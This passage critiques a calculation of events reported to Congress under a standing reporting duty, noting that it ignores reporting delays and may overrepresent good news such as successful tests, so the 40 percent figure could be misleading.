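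The calculation counts every event equally and doesn't account for delay, so a report that arrives eight months late under the standing duty counts as much as one that arrives the next day. The averages also don't show which events officials leave out. Officials would probably report a successful test far more readily than a cancelled one, so the 40 percent of events that reached Congress under a standing duty could be mostly good news.
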